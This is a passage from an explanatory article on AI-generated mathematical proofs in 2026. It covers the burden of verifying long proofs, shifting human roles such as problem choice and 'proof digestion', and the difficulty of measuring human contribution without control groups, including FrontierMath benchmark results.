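Explaining the proof may take far longer. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

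### Where people's effort is going

From May to November, the published accounts describe fewer repairs to individual steps and more work on choosing a direction, verifying results and making them understandable. The change is uneven. Alpöge's guidance in November seems to have shaped the mathematics at least as much as Lackenby's repair did in May, and Aletheia had produced a paper without intervention earlier in the year.

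People need to check only the statement and assumptions of a formal proof, however long it is. An expert still has to read a proof written in ordinary language, and there can easily be more of these proofs than experts can read. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent can take minutes to write a 20-page attempt that an expert needs days to verify. They also warn that mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful reasoning, and that language models produce neat typesetting much more reliably than careful reasoning.

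In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that mathematics should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Models may well take over some of this work too. They already write explanations, and MathCoPilot can explain any step on request. But an explanation succeeds only if people understand the mathematics afterwards, and no proof checker can test that.

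Choosing problems may also matter more when proofs become easier to produce. Lackenby told Zheng and colleagues that he saw no point in having the system solve problems he knew nothing about. A mathematician who knows the field can see which result would be useful and where to take it next. Lackenby extended the answer from finite groups to a much larger class, and a referee then suggested a further extension.

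### What a control group would add

None of these cases includes a comparable attempt without the person's help. Lackenby's repair completed the proof, but the gap concerned only the one-element group, and the same system might have closed it in another run or with a few more hours. Another user, Semon Rezchikov, got a proof from Zheng and colleagues' system after other AI systems had failed on the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues write that it is hard to draw conclusions from individual experiments like this without repeated attempts and controlled conditions.

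The trend over the year is also hard to interpret. The models, problems, tools, amount of computing and people all changed between cases. Successful projects are more likely to produce papers, and Zheng and colleagues say that some of their users found the system less effective. Companies that sell models benefit from accounts in which the model did most of the work, and mathematicians may overrate or underrate their own hints.

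The research group Epoch AI tested the AI co-mathematician without human help on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for the Gemini model it runs on, although it used more computing. To measure what a person adds, researchers could repeat the test with the same amount of computing and a mathematician who can step in but doesn't know the answers, then compare the results.

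But such a study would need many more problems, about 270 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 48% to 60% at the usual significance level. At one day of expert time per problem, the assisted group alone would take one mathematician more than a working year. Unless many mathematicians shared the work, the model would be out of date before the study ended.
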